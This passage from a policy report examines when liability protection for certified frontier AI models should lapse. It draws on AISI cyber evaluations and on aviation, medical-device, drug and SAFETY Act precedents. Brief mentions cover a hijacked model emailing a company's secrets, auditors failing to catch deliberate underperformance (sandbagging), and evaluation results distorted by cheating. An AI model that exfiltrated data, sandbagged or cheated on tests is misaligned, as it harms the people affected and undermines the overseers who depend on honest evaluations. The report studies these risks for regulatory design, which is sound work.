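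AISI has measured a change of the first kind. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated 32-step network attack it gave GPT-5.5. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The model could not finish a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

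Ten attempts are too few to prove an improvement on the first attack. If both versions had the same true success rate, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The second result makes the improvement more believable. A certificate stating that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the industrial attack would have matched the evidence in April but been false in May, even though the model's name had not changed.

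A larger computing budget can make a certificate false even if the model stays the same. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing brought a roughly similar gain in the network simulations, with no sign of levelling off. As computing gets cheaper, attackers will be able to afford longer attempts than the certifier ran.

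A certificate should therefore state the largest budget the certifier tested. A developer that hosts its own model can limit each account to that budget, although an attacker can open several accounts. Nobody can enforce the limit on a model that people download.

### A yearly audit and a four-month doubling

Ball's proposal and Illinois's SB 315 both schedule one audit a year, and AI capabilities can change a great deal between audits. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks by how long an expert would need, and tracks the length that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of about 4 months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

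| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

These estimates are uncertain. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and little data on how long people actually take to do them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of these tasks, so the tests can hardly measure how far ahead they are. Both models did much better than the earlier trend predicted, but AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

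The trend also describes successive new models, and a single model does not become eight times as capable in the year after its release. A yearly audit might be frequent enough for many purposes if a developer never changed its model, tools or safeguards. But developers do change them, and attackers can use newer models to search an old one for weaknesses.

Some parts of a company change slowly enough for yearly checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance, safety culture and security every six or twelve months. They would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor software settings and user behaviour continuously.

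### Four ways to trigger a lapse

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Any change that the next audit can detect | Everything until the term ends |
| Listed change | New versions, training and tools, if they are on the list | New attacks and changes nobody thought to list |
| Measured capability threshold | Any change that raises the score on the chosen test | Dangers that the test does not measure |
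| Continuous monitoring | Changes in settings, behaviour and use that appear in the developer's records | Stolen or downloaded copies, and misuse that looks ordinary |

A fixed term is the easiest rule to administer, and the US SAFETY Act uses one for approvals of anti-terrorism technology. But under a one-year term, a developer that gave its model a dangerous tool in the second week would keep its certificate for another fifty weeks.

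Shorter terms would leave less time for this, but audits are slow. If each certificate lasted a month and each audit took three weeks, auditors would spend 36 weeks a year on one system. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest assurance level, the twelve audits would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but there would be too few auditors to do the work.

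A list of changes is more precise and lets the developer know in advance what will end its protection. But the list must cover combinations of changes. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they let a hijacked model email a company's secrets to a stranger.

Small changes also add up. If each of twelve updates made a model 5% more likely to complete an attack, none would reach a 10% limit on any single change, but the total increase would be about 80%. The certifier should therefore compare each update with the version it tested rather than the previous update.

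A capability threshold avoids the problem of listing every cause, but the test result depends on chance and on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. If a certificate lapsed when a model completed AISI's network attack in more than half of ten attempts, a version with a true success rate of 60% would still keep its certificate 37% of the time. With 100 attempts, that would fall to about 3%. The threshold also works only if someone repeats the test after each change.

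Continuous monitoring can catch changes between tests, but it requires access to the developer's systems and a rule for deciding which alerts matter. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists its conditions, such as the model version, safety settings and how the model is offered to users. A material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until the auditor reviewed it.

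This proposal fits the problem better than a yearly certificate because the certificate ends when a change makes its evidence stop applying. Its main weakness is that "material" is vague. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change in capability should require recertification. A legislature could not leave that question open in a law that takes away victims' claims, because every lawsuit over a disaster would depend on the answer.

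### How two bills decide whether a change matters

Illinois's stalled SB 3444 leaves the decision mostly to the developer. Under the bill, a developer need not publish a safety protocol or a transparency report for a new model if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks from a model it has already evaluated. The same exemption removes the duty to follow the protocol before release, and the developer keeps its immunity.

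The exemption has limits. The word "reasonably" lets a court reject a foolish or convenient prediction. The developer must also compare the new model with one it has evaluated in a similar way, so it cannot justify a long series of small changes by comparing each untested version with the last.

But the exemption relies on the developer's prediction where a test is needed. A developer might honestly expect a later checkpoint to behave much like the earlier one and discover otherwise only if someone tests it. Developers would therefore skip the evaluation in the very cases where a dangerous improvement would surprise them. The bill does not require them to record the reasons for their prediction or tell anyone that they have used the exemption. A protocol must describe how the developer decides when a model needs further assessment, but the developer also designs that process.

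SB 3444 also doesn't address most changes after release. If a developer added tools to the same model two months later, the bill would not require a new report, and the steps the developer took before release would still support its immunity.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers such changes more fully. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are new features, new fine-tuning options and the release of a model's weights. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report by the time it deployed the change.

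That definition is circular, because a change counts if it makes an assessment necessary, and applying the definition requires deciding when one is necessary. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria. Good criteria could name, for example, tools that act on other computers or a minimum rise in a test score. The definition also concerns changes in deployment, so it would not clearly cover a customer giving the model more computing time or a stranger discovering a new jailbreak.

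Other parts of the bill partly address this. If new information or capabilities led an IVO to decide that an earlier finding was "no longer valid", it would have to report that within seven days, in addition to its regular reports. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial modification. The bill gives developers no liability protection that could lapse, but its reporting rules could be a model for a law that does.

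### What aviation and medicine do about changes

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how much of a changed product to re-examine. A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft's design. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) tightened the rules because manufacturers were developing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones.

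A changed aircraft normally has to meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer can use older rules in some cases, including when the FAA finds that the change is not significant. eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, from the online edition of the federal code, requires the FAA to consider the change together with earlier design changes. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation, according to eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

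An AI certifier could copy much of this by testing a significantly changed model with its newest methods and accepting older evidence only for parts that the change did not affect. But a certifier can follow such a rule and still miss a danger, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed soon after take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019. Investigators concentrated on MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from two US agencies and nine other aviation authorities, describes how MCAS grew from a fairly harmless system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing had originally designed it for high-speed turns and then modified it for low speeds.

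The reviewers found that the FAA had followed its rule for changed products. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how the changes combined, how the systems worked together, or how pilots would respond. The reviewers wanted the FAA to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

That is harder for a frontier model. An aircraft has a defined purpose and trained pilots, whereas a model's users may connect it to almost anything. Engineers can also tell which parts of an aircraft a new engine affects, but further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't intend to change. A certifier should therefore start by assuming that further training has changed the whole model.

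The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how it will control their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

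For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. For an update to qualify, the plan could require the software to find at least as many tumours as before on a fixed set of images.

A frontier developer could use a similar plan for stronger filters, bug fixes or a tool with narrow permissions. It would work less well for a major new version, because nobody can list all the model's new abilities in advance. A tumour detector has one job and a known measure of success, whereas a certificate for a frontier model mostly concerns what people must not be able to do with it, including things the developer has not thought of.

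### January, March and June

Suppose a certifier passes a model on its release in January, and the certificate caps the developer's liability at $1 billion. In the tests, the model could write code but not connect to other computers. In March, the developer adds tools that let the model scan networks and run commands on them. In June, an attacker uses the tools to wreck $20 billion of industrial equipment. The certifier first hears of the tools in July and withdraws the certificate.

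At the odds used earlier, the choice of date is worth $7.6 billion to the victims on average.

Now consider a second attacker, who obtained malicious code from the model in February, before the tools existed, and released it in June. The rules treat the two attacks differently:

| The developer keeps its cap if... | Attack with March's tools | Attack with February's code |
|---|---|---|
| the certificate was valid at release | Yes | Yes |
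| nobody had withdrawn the certificate when the harm occurred | Yes | Yes |
| the system still met the certificate's conditions when the harm occurred | No | No |
| the system met those conditions when the attacker used it | No | Yes |

Basing protection on the release date is too generous, because it covers tools that the certifier never saw. SB 3444 comes close to this rule, although it doesn't require a certificate. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 required the model to be certified at the time of the injury. Under that version, the developer could stay protected until July because the certifier didn't know that the tested conditions had changed, unless a court read the bill to require that those conditions still held.

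Using the date of harm would also make the developer lose its cap for the February code because of a change that had nothing to do with the attack. The time of use is the best choice because what matters is whether the certificate described the system as it was when used.

Courts would need records to apply this rule. The developer has the logs, so it should have to prove which version and tools the attacker used. If it has deleted the logs, it should lose the cap. If an attacker used the model in June but never used the new tools, the developer could keep its protection by proving that the March change did not contribute to the attack.

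A developer certificate need not lapse in March just because the product changed. If the certificate covers how the company makes release decisions, the test is whether staff reviewed the tools as their procedures required. If they skipped that review, the company would lose protection for harm the tools caused.

### Who has to notice?

The developer usually knows about a new version or tool before anyone else, but it may have a strong reason to call the change minor. Boeing, for example, would have had to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. The House Transportation Committee calculates that this could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. The developer of the flawed model in the earlier example had an even stronger reason to avoid recertification,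 because it had $760 million at stake.

According to the committee, Boeing also did not promptly tell the FAA or its customers about a fault it found five months after the MAX's approval. An alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so aircraft on which it did not work did not match their certificate. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to delay the repair until 2020. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

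This is a good reason for certificates to lapse automatically. If protection ended only when the certifier withdrew the certificate, a developer could extend it by staying silent. Developers should have to report listed changes before making them, and certifiers should check developers' records for unreported changes. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker that would show recent audit conclusions and update them after material changes. Customers could use it to check that a certificate still applies before connecting a model to a factory.

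A new attack on an unchanged model needs different treatment, because others may learn of it before the developer does. The developer should have a duty to watch for such attacks and give outsiders a way to report them. The time allowed for a repair could then run from the day the developer learned, or should have learned, of the weakness.

### Should withdrawal reach back?

When a certifier withdraws a certificate, the reason should determine how far back the withdrawal goes. If the developer lied to get the certificate, it should lose its protection from the first day. If the developer added untested tools in March, it should lose protection from March onward for harm involving those tools, even if the certifier doesn't withdraw the certificate until July.

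An honest mistake by the certifier is a harder case. Suppose the developer disclosed everything in January and changed nothing afterward, but the certifier missed a flaw that an attacker used in June. If discovering the flaw cancelled the protection back to January, developers would usually lose protection when they needed it, since most disasters would reveal a flaw. If withdrawal applied only to later attacks, the victims of the first one would bear the losses from the certifier's mistake.

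A law that offers real protection has to allow that second result, so the victims need another source of compensation. The law can still deny protection to a developer that knew of the flaw and didn't disclose it. The FRONTIER Act bill gives certifiers more security than this, because an IVO's own immunity depends on holding a licence at the time of its assessment. Losing the licence later would not remove that immunity.

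### Does protection that can vanish give developers any certainty?

Developers can object that they cannot plan a product or buy insurance if a small software change might end their protection and expose them to a $20 billion claim. A strict rule could even reduce safety, because a developer that finds a weakness should release a repair immediately, but its lawyers might want to wait for the certifier.

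This objection is strong when the cause is outside the developer's control or the developer is making an urgent repair. An approved change plan would let the developer strengthen a filter without losing its certificate. For a newly discovered attack, a law could use the timetable in the FRONTIER Act bill. Under the bill, after the IVO reports that a finding is no longer valid, the developer has seven days to describe its response and the IVO has seven more to judge it. Protection could continue for those two weeks and end if the IVO found the response inadequate.

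But attackers would have the same two weeks, and their victims would bear the losses above any cap. During that period, a rebuttable presumption would be fairer than a cap or immunity, because a careless developer could still owe full damages.

The objection is much weaker for the March tools. The developer chose when to add them and could have asked the certifier to test them first. It could also have released them untested and accepted ordinary liability for any harm they caused, while keeping its protection for the uses the certifier had examined. The law can make clear to developers which changes will end their protection without having to protect a system that nobody tested.

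## When has official approval limited liability in other industries?

In the United States, official approval has sometimes protected companies from lawsuits, but the protection has not always matched the depth of the review. Full federal approval protected the maker of a heart catheter, while a quicker clearance did not protect the maker of a pacemaker part. Yet full approval did not protect the maker of a drug. Since 2002, the SAFETY Act has offered makers of anti-terrorism technology a liability cap or something close to immunity, even for products that have never faced a real attack.

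### A heart catheter with full approval

In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor used a balloon catheter made by Medtronic to widen a blocked artery. The label advised against using it in arteries as diseased as his and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred their claims. The barred claims included strict liability and negligence in design, testing, labelling and marketing, according to the Congressional Research Service's case summary, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

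The decision depended on a clause in a 1976 medical device law that bars states from setting device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The justices found that the FDA had set requirements for this catheter, because Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as its approved application described. They also decided that a lawsuit under state law imposes a requirement, because a company that loses one has broken a legal duty to make its product differently. A New York jury therefore could not hold Medtronic liable for failing to make the catheter safer than the version the FDA had approved.

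The FDA gave that approval after a detailed review. A manufacturer must submit every known study of the device's safety and effectiveness, a full description of its components and manufacture, and the proposed label. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application, about 30 weeks of full-time work for one person. It approves a device only after weighing the likely benefits against the risks, and it can refuse, attach conditions or later withdraw its approval. The manufacturer needs permission for any change that affects safety, and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

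Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own rules. If a law gave AI developers the same protection, the victims of the $20 billion attack could sue a developer that had left out a safeguard its approval required. But if the reviewer had approved the model without that safeguard, the victims would have no claim, however careless the omission was.

The Supreme Court defended this result by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Supporters of protection for AI developers could say the same about a model's many satisfied users. The argument is good when an expert body has already weighed those benefits against the risks, but an AI certifier that has only tested for dangers has not done so.

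Justice Stevens agreed with the outcome but wrote that this was the Court's policy argument, and that nothing suggested Congress had reasoned this way in 1976. Congress passed the law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device used by about 2.2 million American women, was linked to 16 deaths. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had meant to give patients more protection, not take away their right to sue. She noted that the law gave no compensation to people injured by approved devices. She also quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who warned that even the most thorough review may miss a problem.

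Stevens added that nobody fully appreciated the clause's significance until many years after Congress passed it. A federal AI law that overrode state "requirements" for certified models might also remove victims' claims, even if legislators never debated liability. A certification law should therefore state whether it bars lawsuits.

### A pacemaker part with a quicker clearance

Medtronic had lost a case under the same clause twelve years earlier. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her pacemaker failed, probably because of a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead because it was "substantially equivalent" to devices on the market before the 1976 law. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her to sue over the lead's design.

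The FDA completed this kind of clearance in an average of 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for full approval. Both averages come from a 1987 congressional hearing and may not describe the agency's later work. The Supreme Court based its decision on what the review covered, not how long it took, and quoted a lower court's description of the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". If the older device was dangerous, the new one could be just as dangerous and still pass. The FDA had never formally reviewed the safety of the lead's design, and it warned Medtronic by letter that the clearance was not an official approval.

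Lohr could also sue over how Medtronic had made and labelled the lead, because the federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to almost all medical devices and required nothing specific of this one.

By this reasoning, an AI certifier could spend 1,200 hours on a review that still didn't justify liability protection, if the review only compared a new model with an old one. Illinois's stalled SB 3444 comes close to that mistake because it would let a developer keep its immunity without a new safety protocol if the developer expects no material difference from a model it has already evaluated. A yearly audit of a developer's general procedures resembles the manufacturing rules in Lohr's case. It may be useful, but it does not establish whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

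Outside reviews of frontier AI have also been short. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, or 144 hours on site if each person worked eight hours a day, although the team did more work elsewhere. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models and still made serious mistakes. An audit at AAL-2, which takes months, could match the FDA's 1,200 hours, but the FDA spent that time on a single device with one medical purpose.

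Congress meant full approval to be the normal route for new high-risk devices, but the FDA could not keep up. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 high-risk devices introduced since 1976 had used the quicker route. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices that way and fully approved 32. An AI scheme with too few auditors would probably come under the same pressure to create a shortcut. The law should not give models approved through a shortcut the same protection as models that had a full review.

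### An approved drug with an inadequate warning

A drug manufacturer must also prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it, yet FDA approval did not protect Wyeth from liability. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, directly into her vein. Some of it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but it had no specific warning about injecting it directly into a vein, which is riskier than using a drip.

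A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had never passed a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices. Wyeth argued that it could not have obeyed both the jury and the FDA, but an FDA rule allowed it to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth could have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but there was none because the agency had paid little attention to the question.

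Phenergan had caused at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s, and Wyeth could have used reports of them to improve the label. The Supreme Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their own products. Lawsuits therefore helped uncover hazards that the agency had missed. This fits Shavell's argument for liability where companies know more than the regulator.

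Of the three cases, Wyeth v. Levine is the most useful guide for frontier models. Medtronic needed permission to redesign its catheter, so a jury's demand for a safer design would have conflicted with the one the FDA had approved. An AI developer can usually strengthen a filter the same day it learns of a new attack, much as Wyeth could strengthen its label. If a certificate leaves the developer free to add safeguards, it provides little reason to excuse the developer for failing to add them.

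A legislature could strengthen the case for protection by forbidding developers to change certified models without permission, except for urgent repairs.

Levine's case also bears on Ball's plan to protect developers when others misuse their models. The physician assistant gave a larger dose than the label recommended and may have continued after Levine complained of pain. Wyeth argued that this should relieve it of responsibility, but the jury disagreed because a better warning would have prevented the injury. A similar issue arises when a model lacks a safeguard that would have stopped an attacker, although the attacker, unlike the physician assistant, intends the harm.

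The trial judge still let jurors consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but told them that compliance did not prove the warnings were adequate. California's new law gives AI audits much the same role.

As a middle course, Justice Breyer suggested that the FDA might be able to issue formal rules stating when a particular label sets a maximum as well as a minimum, and that such rules could block lawsuits demanding more. An AI law could work the same way. If a certifier had rejected a proposed safeguard for good reasons, such as that it would also block security researchers, the developer could have protection against a claim that it should have used that safeguard, but it would have no protection on questions the certifier had never considered.

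### What the SAFETY Act gives and what it asks

The SAFETY Act encourages companies to sell technology that prevents terrorist attacks or limits their damage. The maker of a bomb detector, for example, could face enormous claims if the detector missed a bomb in a crowded stadium. The Department of Homeland Security can reduce that liability in two ways.

One is designation, which limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires. It also rules out punitive damages and reduces victims' awards by any compensation they receive from other sources. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2006) lists what the department considers, including:

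- whether the government has used the technology before, or other evidence shows that it works;
- whether scientific studies can feasibly show how far it reduces harm;
- whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without protection;
- whether the possible liability is extremely large or impossible to quantify.

The applicant has to supply the evidence, which can include its own test results and confidential studies. The department may commission further studies or rely on an independent laboratory, but it doesn't have to. It can approve a product that fails some of the criteria, and it can count substantial equivalence to an already designated product in an applicant's favour. Equivalence, which could not protect Medtronic from Lohr's claim, can therefore help a seller obtain a liability cap under this Act. The department normally decides within 90 days of receiving a complete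 application.

The cap may be low compared with the harm. The department cannot require more insurance than the world market offers, or so much that it unreasonably distorts the product's price. If it required $500 million of cover and an attack did $20 billion of damage, victims could recover at most 2.5% of their losses from the seller, even if the seller could afford to pay much more. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, the cap could be lowest for the risks that insurers were least willing to cover.

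The other form of protection is certification, which a seller can receive in addition to designation. The US Code's *Litigation management* (2019) requires the department to review the design comprehensively and decide whether the technology will work as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller carries out the safety and hazard analyses and gives them to the department.

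Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the government contractor defence applies. That defence normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications, but the Act extends it to products sold to private customers. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department, so proving that the design was careless is not enough. The presumption is therefore much closer to immunity than the one once included in California's SB 813.

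A designation lasts five to eight years under the regulations, and the Department of Homeland Security describes five years as typical. Products under development can get a shorter designation, usually for three years. Units sold during a designation's term keep their protection indefinitely. The seller must report any change that takes the product outside its approved description, but such a change never ends the designation automatically, and it counts as approved if the department does not respond within 60 days.

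Courts had not tested the Act's protections by December 2015, thirteen years after Congress passed it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The Act was therefore still weak evidence of how such protection works after a disaster. Nobody had seen how judges would treat a certified product that failed badly, or whether victims could obtain the records they would need to prove fraud.

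### Could the SAFETY Act cover AI?

The Act already covers some AI products, because its regulations include software and information technology. A company could apply for protection for an AI system that searches airport scans for weapons.

A general-purpose frontier model would be a poor fit for the Act. To qualify, a technology must have the specific purpose of preventing terrorist acts or limiting their harm. The protection applies only when someone has deployed the technology to defend against an attack, respond to it or recover from it, and the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that the attack was an act of terrorism. In the $20 billion example, the model helped the attacker, so the Act would not protect its developer.

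Congress could extend the Act to frontier models or copy its rules into a new law. For each precedent, the next table shows what the victims of the $20 billion attack could recover from the developer if an AI law copied it.

| Precedent | What the victims could recover |
|---|---|
| Full device approval | Up to $20 billion, but only if the developer broke the terms of its approval |
| Quicker device clearance | Up to $20 billion for negligence |
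| Drug approval | Up to $20 billion for negligence, with the approval as evidence for the developer |
| SAFETY Act designation | At most the required insurance |
| SAFETY Act certification | Probably nothing, unless the developer deceived the reviewer |

### How frontier models compare

Frontier models differ from all of these products in ways that make a reviewer's job harder.

| Product | Defined use | Stable product | Accepted tests | Operating data | Reviewer's power |
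|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully approved device | Stated on the label | Safety changes need permission | Studies of safety and effectiveness | Maker must report deaths and serious injuries | Can keep it off the market |
| Device with quicker clearance | Narrow medical purpose | Must remain equivalent to an older device | Comparison with that device | Older device's record, if anyone has studied it | Can refuse clearance, but rarely did |
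| Prescription drug | Stated on the label | Maker can strengthen warnings | Substantial evidence of effectiveness | Can build up over decades | Can keep it off the market |
| SAFETY Act technology | Protection against terrorism | Routine changes allowed | Vary with the technology | Often little from real attacks | Can refuse protection |
| Frontier model | Almost anything | Changes often | Evaluators disagree on methods | Plentiful, but criminals hide misuse | Can refuse a certificate under Ball's plan |

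The biggest obstacle to certifying frontier models this way is that they have no defined use. The FDA judged Medtronic's catheter under the conditions on its label, so it could weigh the device's benefits against its harms for a particular group of patients. A certifier can't do that for a model that one person uses to write software and another uses to plan a cyberattack. It could do so for a product built on the model, such as a tool that summarises hospital records, and a legislature could grant liability protection for that use alone.

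Test methods are also less settled for AI models than for the products the FDA reviews. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. An FDA reviewer may disagree with a manufacturer about what a study shows, but an AI certifier might have to decide what a test measures before interpreting its results.

Frontier models produce more operating data, since a popular model can handle more requests in a day than a type of catheter has patients in all its time on the market. But an injured patient usually goes to a doctor, who may report the problem, while an attacker has good reason to keep quiet. The Phenergan case also shows that data do not help if nobody acts on them. Reports of amputations accumulated for decades before Levine's injury, yet the label still had no specific warning about the method that injured her.

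A certifier under Ball's plan would also have much less power than the FDA. If it refused a certificate, the developer could still release the model and accept ordinary liability, which would worry a start-up with few assets much less than a rich company.

### Has uncertainty stopped legislators before?

The SAFETY Act gives supporters of AI liability protection a good reply to the complaint that evaluation science is too weak. Large terrorist attacks are rare, so a seller usually has little evidence of how its product would perform in one. Congress offered protection anyway, and the regulations list an "extraordinarily unquantifiable" liability risk among the reasons to grant it. Legislators could decide to accept the same uncertainty for frontier models that they accepted for bomb detectors.

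This shows that uncertainty alone does not rule out liability protection. But a product that guards against rare attacks can still be easy to test. For example, an airport can hide a thousand dummy bombs in luggage and count how many the detector finds. Certifiers can similarly plant flaws in AI models, but auditors have not yet shown that they can reliably find those flaws.

The two kinds of product also create different risks. If a detector misses a bomb, the people in the building are usually no worse off than they would be without a detector, unless they relied on it and dropped other precautions. A frontier model could give attackers new abilities. Protecting its developer from liability might therefore lead to more attacks, while protecting the maker of a useful detector should reduce the harm attacks do.

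The department also considers whether a seller would keep its technology off the market if it had no liability protection. Frontier developers already release powerful models without such protection, so most would have trouble meeting this criterion.

A defensive AI product might be a better candidate for liability protection. Suppose a company builds a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in power stations' software, but refuses to sell it because one bad repair could cause a blackout. A regulator could test the tool on copies of that software, limit the protection to that use and require the company to carry insurance. If an attacker later used the same underlying model to break into a power station, the developer could still face an ordinary lawsuit.

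## Who pays when a certified model causes harm?

Suppose the victims of the $20 billion attack win in court because both the developer and the certifier were careless. The law caps the developer's liability at $1 billion, and the certifier can pay only $50 million. The victims collect $1.05 billion, and they, their insurers and the state bear the other $18.95 billion.

Other rules would split the loss differently:

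| Rule | Developer pays | Certifier pays | Public fund pays | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion cap | $1 billion | $50 million | Nothing | $18.95 billion |
| Immunity for the developer | Nothing | $50 million | Nothing | $19.95 billion |
| Unlimited liability, rich developer | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unlimited liability, developer with $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | Nothing | $14.95 billion |
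| $1 billion cap and a $10 billion fund | $1 billion | $50 million | $10 billion | $8.95 billion |

Unlimited liability compensates victims in full only if the developer has enough money. A public fund helps victims even if the developer can't pay, but the money has to come from taxpayers or from a levy on developers.

The victims' own insurance would cover part of the remaining loss. If property insurers paid $8 billion of the $18.95 billion and the government gave $3 billion in disaster relief (both invented figures), the victims would still lose $7.95 billion. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the damage. A cap limits that right too, so insurers would have to recover the money through higher premiums, including from customers who have never used an AI model.

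### Suing TÜV Rheinland over breast implants

The table assumes that victims can sue the certifier. Women with faulty breast implants have spent more than a decade establishing whether they can.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval from an independent "notified body" before it could sell its implants in Europe. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a silicone gel different from the one in its approved file. PIP went into liquidation that month, and its managers were later convicted of fraud. The reinsurer Gen Re suggests that victims sued TÜV partly because PIP had too little liability insurance. A cap on developers' liability would give the victims of an AI disaster the same reason to sue the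 certifier.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also found that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can claim damages from them.

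Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, according to the case history attached to an earlier order, *Ablehnung eines Richters am Bundesgerichtshof wegen öffentlicher Äußerungen auf einer Fachtagung* (2016). In another German case, a health insurer sued TÜV for €50,287.15, the cost of further operations on 26 women. In *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), the BGH ruled that the women had no rights under TÜV's contract with PIP. PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, and the women had not relied on TÜV's work, which they could not see, when choosing their implants. However, the BGH found that German medical device law is meant to protect patients, so a notified body that breaks it can owe them damages in tort. It sent the case back to a lower court, which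 had rejected the claim without examining whether TÜV did anything wrong.

French courts examined TÜV's conduct and reached different conclusions. In 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV had done nothing wrong. In 2021, in a different group of claims, the same court became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million in total. These were advance payments, made before doctors had assessed each woman's injuries.

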